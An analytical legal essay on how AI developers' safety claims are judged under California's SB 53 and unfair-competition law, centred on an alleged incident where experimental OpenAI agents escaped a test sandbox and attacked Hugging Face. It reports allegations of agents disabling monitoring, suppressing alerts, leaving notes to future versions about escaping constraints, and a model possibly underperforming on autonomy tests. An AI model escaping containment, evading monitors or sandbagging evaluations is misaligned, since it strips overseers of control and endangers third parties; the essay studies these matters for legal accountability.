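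A court would first have to decide what the framework meant. Under California's Civil Code, courts resolve any remaining uncertainty in a contract against the party that caused it. A framework is not a contract, but the same reasoning applies because the developer chose the words and could have changed them. Similarly, under the Federal Trade Commission's 1983 policy statement on deception, a seller whose advertising claim has two reasonable meanings is liable if one of them is false.

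OpenAI could respond that courts usually resolve doubts about a penalty in the defendant's favour, because people deserve fair warning of what the law forbids. That argument is weaker here because OpenAI wrote the unclear words itself.

OpenAI has a better argument based on the purpose of the safeguards, which is to guard against a model that misbehaves on its own initiative. A model that cannot work alone for long has less opportunity to do so. The Midas Project could reply that the safeguards are also meant for models that hide their abilities. Such a model might deliberately do badly on an autonomy test, and under OpenAI's reading, the safeguards designed to deal with it would not be required because of its low score.

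Even if a court adopted the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI's *statements* about compliance could still qualify for the exception, provided its own reading was honest and reasonable. Two US Supreme Court decisions suggest how a judge might approach that question. In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), the Court held that an insurer that had misread a federal law on credit reports had not been reckless, because the text was unclear and the insurer's reading was not objectively unreasonable. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), pharmacies allegedly overcharged government health programmes by misreporting their "usual and customary" prices. They argued that the phrase was open to a reasonable reading under which their claims were true. The Court held unanimously that their state of mind depended on what they believed when they submitted the claims, not on a reading their lawyers came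 up with later.

Neither decision interprets a state AI law, but they match the exception's two requirements well. The developer's reading must be plausible, and the developer must have actually held it when making the statement.

### What record would show good faith?

OpenAI published its explanation along with the model, so it did not invent the narrow reading in response to the Midas Project. The safety report does not by itself establish when the company adopted that reading, or why. If the release team discovered it only after learning that the safeguards would not be ready in time, the reading would look like an excuse. Internal records could settle this:

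| Record | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Notes from the drafting of the framework that tie the safeguards to autonomy | OpenAI had meant the narrow reading from the start |
| A memo from before the release decision that sets out both readings and gives reasons for choosing one | Staff noticed the ambiguity and dealt with it honestly |
| An earlier decision that used the same reading when nothing depended on it | The reading was not adopted to save this launch |
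| A plan to build the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, abandoned shortly before release | Staff had understood the framework as the Midas Project does |
| No mention of the issue until the last draft of the safety report | Little in either direction, though a careful company would have noticed earlier |

The memo would be the easiest of these for any developer to produce, and it should include the strongest argument for the interpretation the company rejects.

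A developer that finds its framework unclear can amend it. SB 53 requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If a court concluded that OpenAI's explanation narrowed the rule instead of clarifying it, a passage in a safety report about one model would probably not have met this requirement.

### Which of OpenAI's statements could be false?

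Someone who accused OpenAI of misleading the public about GPT-5.3-Codex would have to identify a particular misleading sentence. The spokesperson told Nolan that the company was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". This is an opinion, and under the reasoning in *Omnicare* it could mislead if OpenAI had left out an important fact about its basis, such as advice from its own lawyers that the safeguards were mandatory. But the safety report disclosed the interpretation OpenAI was relying on, so anyone who had read it could disagree with that interpretation. This makes it harder to argue that the claim of compliance misled them.

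The spokesperson also said that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities based on proxy evaluations", which is a narrower claim than saying the model lacked autonomy. To show that the spokesperson's statement was false or misleading, an accuser would need evidence that the model had done well on a proxy evaluation, or that the testers had made so little effort to elicit its abilities that a low score was uninformative.

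The relevant knowledge is that of the staff who ran the proxy tests, the members of the Safety Advisory Group, and whoever wrote or approved the claims. It also includes what the framework's drafters knew about their own intentions. If one of the drafters had told the release team that the safeguards applied to every high-risk model, OpenAI would have trouble showing that its reading of the framework was honest unless it could also show why the team disagreed.

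OpenAI could have taken two precautions with little effort. It could have decided before testing what proxy score would count as long-range autonomy, and what it would do if the results were inconclusive. It could also have written down why the earlier model's success on public benchmarks did not suggest that GPT-5.3-Codex was autonomous. It may have done both, but the public evidence does not settle the matter. The proxy thresholds, the advisory group's reasoning and the drafting history would help settle it.

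A state would also have to prove that, in February, the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's framework under SB 53. OpenAI now uses the Frontier Governance Framework for that law, but it came out only on May 28.

### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general alleged in an August 3 letter to Altman that OpenAI had missed several red flags. They wrote that monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests, that an agent had left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, about getting free of the company's constraints, and that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from many evaluations running at once. The attorneys general took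 these claims from press reports, so the letter is not independent evidence for them.

The letter demanded that OpenAI stop this kind of test until it showed it could run one safely. It also asked OpenAI to preserve its records, including those on earlier intrusions, its public statements about the July incident, and any complaints or recommendations about testing safeguards. Those are largely the records a court would need to judge whether the company's assurances were honest and reasonable.

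Bonta's office announced its own investigation in September and served a subpoena on September 30, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On November 16, the office sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in sandboxes (isolated test environments) strong enough to contain them. Yet, according to the complaint, OpenAI broke its internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. In the weeks before the attack, OpenAI allegedly "ignored or missed" signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other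 organisations' resources. The state adds that OpenAI claims to have learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days after it happened.

California alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the state, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

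OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He added that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since July, strengthened its safeguards, and engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

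In a report on August 26, OpenAI acknowledged part of the state's case, that experimental models had bypassed controls meant to isolate them from the internet. The claims that OpenAI had seen warning signs, broken its policies and misled the public remain allegations. The figure of 80 is also an allegation, since it comes from the state's summary of what OpenAI told investigators.

### What California's unfair competition law requires

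The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A practice is fraudulent under this law if it is likely to deceive the public. Unlike in an ordinary fraud case, the Attorney General does not need to show that the company intended to deceive anyone, or that anyone relied on the statement or lost money.

The law is harsher than SB 53 in one important respect, because it contains no general exception for statements that were honest and reasonable. A developer that took excellent precautions could still be liable for a deceptive claim. The precautions would affect the penalty. Courts must consider how serious, persistent and wilful the misconduct was, along with the defendant's assets.

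The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. At that rate, 400 violations would cost one defendant as much as a single maximum penalty under SB 53. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties, at $1,250 per violation, for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The court struck out roughly another $42 million for conversations between sales staff and doctors, because the state had not proved what the staff said. Bonta's office will likewise need to show what OpenAI said and which of the two defendants said it.

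OpenAI might argue that its blog posts about safety are contributions to public debate, which the US Constitution protects more strongly than advertising. Nike made this argument when an activist sued over its public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court held that a company's factual claims about its own operations can be commercial speech if the company makes them to promote sales. The parties later settled, so no court decided whether Nike's statements were false. A description of how OpenAI tests its models resembles Nike's claims about factories more closely than an essay by Altman on the future of AI would.

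OpenAI could also argue that California's legislators chose to excuse honest and reasonable safety statements in SB 53, and that the state should not get around this choice by suing under the older Unfair Competition Law. Under *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), a plaintiff cannot use that law against conduct that another statute clearly permits. But the argument faces a serious obstacle, because SB 53 only exempts these statements from its own prohibitions and does not declare them lawful for every purpose.

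To win its public nuisance claim, the state must prove a substantial and unreasonable interference with rights that the community shares, but it does not have to prove that a statement was false. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) notes that the state points to the danger that uncontrolled agents could disrupt power grids, hospitals and banks. Knowledge could matter more to this claim, because in a 2017 case about lead paint, a California appeals court required proof that the manufacturers had actually known of the hazard when they promoted the paint for use in homes.

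### Why the suit does not rest on SB 53

The complaint's title page cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's section on public nuisance, and its introduction does not mention SB 53. This may be because SB 53's reporting duty did not cover the July incident. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the incident did not meet the threshold. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that a developer must report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

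SB 53 excludes only deception that occurs in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". Outside such evaluations, the law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and that test was not obviously designed to elicit deception of OpenAI. The state would still have to prove the deception and the increased risk, and apparently it either did not think it could or did not try.

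Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI has asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. That request is consistent with the view that the present law did not require a report, but it does not prove it.

The reporting duty is also separate from the ban on misleading statements. A company can have no duty to report an escape and still break the law by falsely claiming that its sandboxes prevent escapes. SB 53 requires large developers' frameworks to address catastrophic risk from models they use internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. According to Headwaters Wire's AI-assisted report *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI lacked the continuous monitoring its Preparedness Framework called for.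 If OpenAI had publicly claimed to follow its framework on this point, the ban could apply.

The state could therefore still bring SB 53 into the case through the Unfair Competition Law's ban on unlawful practices. It would then have to address the exception for honest and reasonable statements, which it now avoids by arguing instead that OpenAI's assurances were likely to deceive. As of early December, neither an amended complaint nor a formal answer from OpenAI is known.

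### Testing the state's allegations

The state describes OpenAI's assurances mostly in its own words, so the table treats them as allegations.

| Alleged statement | What would make it deceptive | What could answer the allegation |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental tests took place under "constant oversight" | Some tests ran without monitoring, or nobody responded to alerts | Monitoring logs, or text that limited the claim to certain tests |
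| The sandboxes could contain the models | The sandboxes had a serious weakness when OpenAI made the claim | A nearby warning that containment could fail |
| OpenAI disclosed 27 losses of control | Readers would take 27 as the total, and OpenAI had recorded more by then | A stated cut-off date, or a narrower definition of an incident |

The judge in the SolarWinds case dismissed claims about general praise for the company's security but let those about specific precautions proceed. "Constant oversight" is specific enough to check against a log. "Robust monitoring" is vaguer, and OpenAI could argue that reasonable readers would not take it as a factual promise.

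The gap between 27 and 80 incidents could have an innocent explanation, although it looks damaging. OpenAI might have found the other incidents after it published the lower number, much as Anthropic found a fourth incident in transcripts that its first search had missed. It might also have included minor lapses in its count for the investigators but left them out of a public list of serious ones. If the state's complaint is that OpenAI stayed silent about at least 53 incidents, whether OpenAI knew about them matters more, because federal courts applying California's consumer laws to hidden product defects have generally required proof that the seller knew about the defect.

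The phrase "ignored or missed" also raises a question of knowledge. If an engineer saw an alert that an agent had escaped and did nothing, a court applying the ordinary American rule would probably treat OpenAI as knowing about the escape, and might consider the misconduct more wilful. If the alert went to a channel that nobody read, the dispute would be about whether a careful company would have found it. The state has so far alleged both possibilities together. Its case would be stronger if it named the person who received each warning and established whether that person had any part in OpenAI's public assurances.

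Dates matter just as much. Boone reports that OpenAI announced in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The announcement bears much more directly on anything OpenAI said about its monitoring after making the discovery than on an assurance from the spring, which it cannot by itself prove was dishonest.

A court considering OpenAI's precautions should not fault the company for removing some safeguards for the test, since evaluators often have to. But the sandbox and the monitoring then become the main protection for everyone else, so a careful developer would ask people who did not build the sandbox to try to break out of it, and would have a test stop automatically if an agent reached an outside system. It would also report every escape to the people who write its public assurances, so that they could withdraw any statement that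 was no longer true.

Pusateri's point that every major lab faces the same challenge is relevant to what was feasible. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that groups such as METR have told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. But a common practice can still be careless, as the court held in *The T.J. Hooper* about tug owners without radios. The shared challenge also does little to excuse a misleading description, because a company that finds containment difficult can tell the public so.

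It is hard to tell from public documents what safeguards OpenAI had before July. The missing evidence includes the monitoring logs, the results of any earlier attempts to break the sandbox, the messages about the alleged warning signs, and the full list of incidents with the date OpenAI discovered each one.

The two sides already disagree about access to this material. The state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with a "smattering" of public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. Companies sometimes have good reasons to resist a broad subpoena, and a judge may have to decide how much OpenAI must hand over. At trial, however, California's Evidence Code would allow the court to distrust weak evidence from a party that could have produced stronger evidence. OpenAI therefore has a strong reason to produce its logs if they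 show that someone was watching the tests.

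## Would a strict standard make developers test less and say less?

Logs can also prove that nobody was watching, and a company that expects this has a reason not to keep them. Developers have the same reason not to run tests. An alarming result from a biological-weapons study is evidence against any reassuring statement the developer publishes, and an Attorney General can't find that result if the developer never runs the study. A company that publishes little also has fewer statements to defend. A law against misleading safety statements could therefore leave the public knowing less about dangerous models than before.

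### How testing creates evidence against the tester

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan describes this problem in tort, the law under which injured people sue for compensation. A company that investigates its product can cite its diligence in court, but its records also create "attack surface" for the other side's lawyers, who can use them to help prove that the product caused the injury and that the company knew of the danger, which can lead to punitive damages. Makers of cars and chemicals face the same temptation not to investigate, but regulators can make them test and report. Ramakrishnan thinks the temptation is probably stronger for AI developers, who have no comparable regulator.

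Holding developers liable regardless of fault would only partly solve the problem. Proof of carelessness would still increase punitive damages, and proof that the model caused the harm would become more damaging to the developer, because a victim would have to prove little else. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to let anyone download a model or to offer it only through the developer's own servers. The servers keep logs that could link a cyberattack to the model, so the developer has a reason to allow downloads even though that is riskier. Under a negligence rule, a jury could at least hold that choice against the developer.

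*The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) identified a similar problem with companies that monitor their own staff. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) illustrates it with an example. Without monitoring, employees commit five offences and the authorities discover one in five. With monitoring, employees commit three, but the authorities discover half of them, partly by using the company's own records. If the fine is *F* for each discovered offence, the company expects to pay 5 × 1/5 × *F* = *F* without monitoring and 3 × 1/2 × *F* = 1.5*F* with it. Monitoring prevents two offences but raises expected fines by half. A larger fine does not help, because it increases both figures in proportion.

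Suppose the five offences are five false sentences in a system card, and monitoring means checking each sentence before publication. The table assumes that the fine is $1 million per discovered falsehood and that a company that did not check always loses.

| Rule | Expected fines without checking | Expected fines with checking |
|---|---|---|
| No excuse for careful companies | $1 million | $1.5 million |
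| An excuse that courts always apply correctly | $1 million | $0 |
| An excuse that courts wrongly refuse to one careful company in five | $1 million | $300,000 |

Under the last rule, checking is worth up to $700,000 to the company. But if courts wrongly refused the excuse two-thirds of the time, checking would save the company nothing. So an unpredictable standard of care can discourage testing almost as much as strict liability does.

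California, New York and Illinois all excuse honest and reasonable mistakes, which partly answers Arlen's problem, but the excuse applies only under their AI laws. A developer might use its log to persuade an Attorney General that it was careful, and an injured person might then use the same log to help win a tort case. Section 11 gives no such excuse to a company that sells shares to the public. The excuse also protects a company whose tests missed a danger but does little for one whose tests found it, so a developer that expects bad results can still gain by not running the test.

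Constructive knowledge and the rule on wilful blindness are both meant to remove that gain. Constructive knowledge works well for an unread log, because a court can read the log and see what the company would have learned, but much less well for a study that nobody carried out. If experts disagree about how to detect hidden aims in a model, a court can hardly say what a reasonable search for them would have found. And under the state AI laws, what the company should have known matters only once it has made a statement.

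### Does SB 53 reward silence?

An early objection to SB 53 was that any statement about catastrophic risk might later prove "materially false or misleading", so companies would be safest avoiding the subject, especially in interviews and blog posts. Securities law creates a similar incentive. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that the main fraud rule's ban on misleading statements covers half-truths but not pure silence.

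SB 53's disclosure rules are the usual reply to the worry that developers would say less, but they answer it better for the main conclusions of a system card than for the details. The law makes large frontier developers publish a framework and, when they release a new frontier model, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results. It sets no particular standard for the details. A company could replace "in 400 attempts the model never completed the task" with "we assessed this risk and found it acceptable", which would give readers almost no information and be very hard to prove false.

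The reply fails completely where no law requires a report. SB 53 does not require developers to discuss models below the compute threshold or chatbots' effects on teenagers, and its duty to report incidents apparently did not cover the July escape from OpenAI's test environment. California's lawsuit over that escape alleges a gap between the number of losses of control OpenAI disclosed and the number it admitted to investigators. Other companies' lawyers have probably noticed that California could not have alleged this gap if OpenAI had never published a count.

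Still, developers will keep publishing reassurances because they help to win customers and investors, and the law is meant to penalize unsupported ones. A strict standard is more likely to discourage candid statements that have no commercial benefit, such as a researcher's blog post about a worrying result or a partial list of near-misses. A developer can reduce the risk of a penalty by stating what the list leaves out, but it is easier to publish nothing.

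No known study has measured whether SB 53 has changed how much developers test or publish. Anthropic still publishes long system cards with many unflattering results, which is mildly reassuring. But we don't know what it would have published without the law, or what it decided not to test.

### Do compliance programmes reduce misconduct?

Excusing careful companies creates the opposite worry, that companies will pay to look careful. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), the law professor Kimberly Krawiec argues that American law has encouraged this for years. Federal sentencing guidelines reduce a company's fine if it had an "effective" programme for preventing crime, and many other areas of law offer similar credit. But a company can easily copy the outward signs of such a programme, like a code of conduct and a training course, and courts struggle to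 tell whether the programme works.

Sexual harassment cases show how this can happen. Since 1998, American employers have been able to defend against some claims of harassment by a supervisor by proving that they took reasonable care to prevent and promptly correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the procedures they offered. The Supreme Court never said that a written policy was enough, but Krawiec cites a 2002 appeal that held an employer was entitled to win as a matter of law because it had a policy, a complaint procedure the employee had not used, and a two-hour training session.

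The research Krawiec reviewed gives little reason to trust such programmes:

- In one study, a researcher interviewed 57 employees at four large Canadian companies, for about an hour each, about their employers' ethics codes. They could not give specific examples of the codes changing their behaviour, and some had never consulted them.
- Another compared companies' codes with the actions that four federal agencies took against 485 corporations from 1973 to 1980, and found little relationship between the two.
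- A third tested nearly all the features that the sentencing guidelines recommend against companies' records of workplace safety violations. The programmes did not reduce violations, and companies with more of these features had *more* wilful and repeated ones.

Krawiec found only three large studies of the kind of programme the guidelines recommend, including the last two in this list, and none showed that such programmes deterred lawbreaking.

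These results are weaker evidence of failure than they look. A company may adopt a programme because it has already been in trouble, which would produce the same correlation. The studies of violations also counted only those that the authorities had discovered. In Arlen and Kraakman's example, monitoring reduces offences from five to three but raises the average number discovered from 1 to 1.5, so a researcher using official records would wrongly conclude that monitoring had increased offences. It seems nobody had established whether these programmes worked, so having one is still a poor reason to excuse a company.

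Courts can avoid much of this problem with safety statements by judging the work behind the disputed sentence and giving little weight to the developer's general compliance programme. An independent expert can repeat a safety test if the developer has kept the model and the test protocol, but nobody can rerun ethics training to see whether it changed anyone's behaviour. A developer can also test its own reviewers by planting faulty logs among the real ones. If they catch 18 of 20, that is much better evidence of care than a certificate saying they attended a course.

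### Burden of proof and credit for corrections

The burden of proof affects what companies choose to record. Having no records helps a developer if the state must prove it was careless, but hurts it if it must prove it was careful. For tort cases about plainly dangerous model behaviour, Ramakrishnan suggests either letting the jury infer negligence from that behaviour or, more strongly, making the developer disprove negligence.

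The stronger version suits statements the law requires, since a developer cannot avoid the burden by keeping quiet. For voluntary statements, a legislature worried that developers would say less could use the milder version. The developer would then have to answer the inference but would not lose merely because the evidence was evenly balanced. None of the three states draws this distinction.

Credit for prompt correction has to be generous to work. Suppose a developer discovers that it carelessly published a false statement, and thinks the state has a 20% chance of finding out. If the fine is $1 million, staying quiet has an expected cost of $200,000. If the state halves the fine for companies that come forward, confessing costs $500,000, so the developer stays quiet. Confessing would cost less than staying quiet only if the reduction were more than 80%. Arlen and Kraakman make the same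 criticism of the federal guidelines, under which a large company that reported an offence, cooperated and accepted responsibility might have its fine reduced by only half.

The 60-day grace period that industry groups wanted in SB 53 would have been too lenient, because a developer could have published first and checked only when someone complained. A better rule would greatly reduce the penalty only for a company that found the error itself and corrected it before the state or a journalist asked about it.

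### Protecting candid reviews

Some American states have tried to encourage companies to audit their own environmental compliance by keeping the audits secret from the courts. At least 18 had some form of this privilege by the end of 1996. Arlen and Kraakman object that the privilege also hides evidence against the employees responsible, and that it removes a deterrent to auditing but gives companies no reason to audit. Applied to an AI developer, it would also prevent a court from judging the company's care, because the court could not see the developer's internal reviews.

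California's rule for hospital peer review is a more promising model. When doctors on a peer-review committee examine a colleague's mistakes, the state's Evidence Code keeps the committee's records out of most private lawsuits. But in *Arnett v. Dal Cielo* (1996), the California Supreme Court let the state medical board subpoena those records. A similar rule could protect an evaluator's frank opinions from private plaintiffs while still letting the Attorney General obtain them. The protection should not cover test results, because injured people would then lose the evidence they most need.

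A broader option is a safe harbour, which would protect any company that followed an approved set of procedures. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) warns that this would weaken companies' incentive to do more than the procedures require and could freeze safety practices while the field is still young. It suggests that legislators could instead require companies to investigate and document risks, and specify that doing so counts as *evidence* of care. A court could still find that a company had followed the procedures badly.

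Arlen also opposes a complete defence for companies with compliance programmes, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Corporate Crime and Prosecutorial Discretion*. Under the scheme she and Kraakman prefer, careful companies pay a reduced penalty, so they still bear the cost of the harm their business causes. That makes sense for toxic waste, which society wants less of, but less sense for safety statements, because the public benefits from accurate ones. Penalising companies for honest and careful mistakes would lead them to make fewer safety statements.

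### How large should the penalty be?

Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). California's maximum penalty of $1 million is about 0.006% of that, or roughly eight minutes' revenue. Anthropic made an operating loss that quarter, so revenue overstates what it could comfortably pay. Even so, a fine of this size would hardly affect its decisions, though the bad publicity might.

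Arlen and Kraakman set the basic penalty at the harm divided by the chance of discovery. If a false statement does $10 million of harm and the state discovers one in five such statements, the penalty should be $50 million. At the same rate of discovery, a $1 million cap is high enough only for harms of up to $200,000.

Hamdani and Klement argue that harsh penalties on a whole professional firm, such as an accounting firm, might discourage monitoring within it. An AI developer is organised differently, but the first row of the earlier table shows a similar effect. Without an excuse for careful companies, a larger fine makes checking even less attractive. With a reliable excuse, a larger fine makes checking more attractive. If the fine were $10 million and courts wrongly refused the excuse to one careful company in five, checking would be worth up to $7 million, enough to pay for the $3 million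 repeat study considered earlier.

It therefore makes sense to combine a high maximum penalty with a dependable excuse for developers who took reasonable precautions. A maximum set as a share of revenue, like the EU's 3% of turnover, would rise as the company grew. A court could still impose a far smaller penalty for a minor error, as it can under the American laws.

Even a very large penalty cannot make a developer look for a danger that it is free not to mention. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislators could allow extra damages when a developer harms someone and had not taken reasonable measures to discover and disclose the incident, or had not hired competent independent investigators. But he doubts that any change to liability would be enough, and argues that the law must require developers to investigate their models' risks and must empower independent parties to check that they do it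 properly. Under such a rule, a developer that skipped a required biological-weapons study would break the law even if it published nothing about biology.
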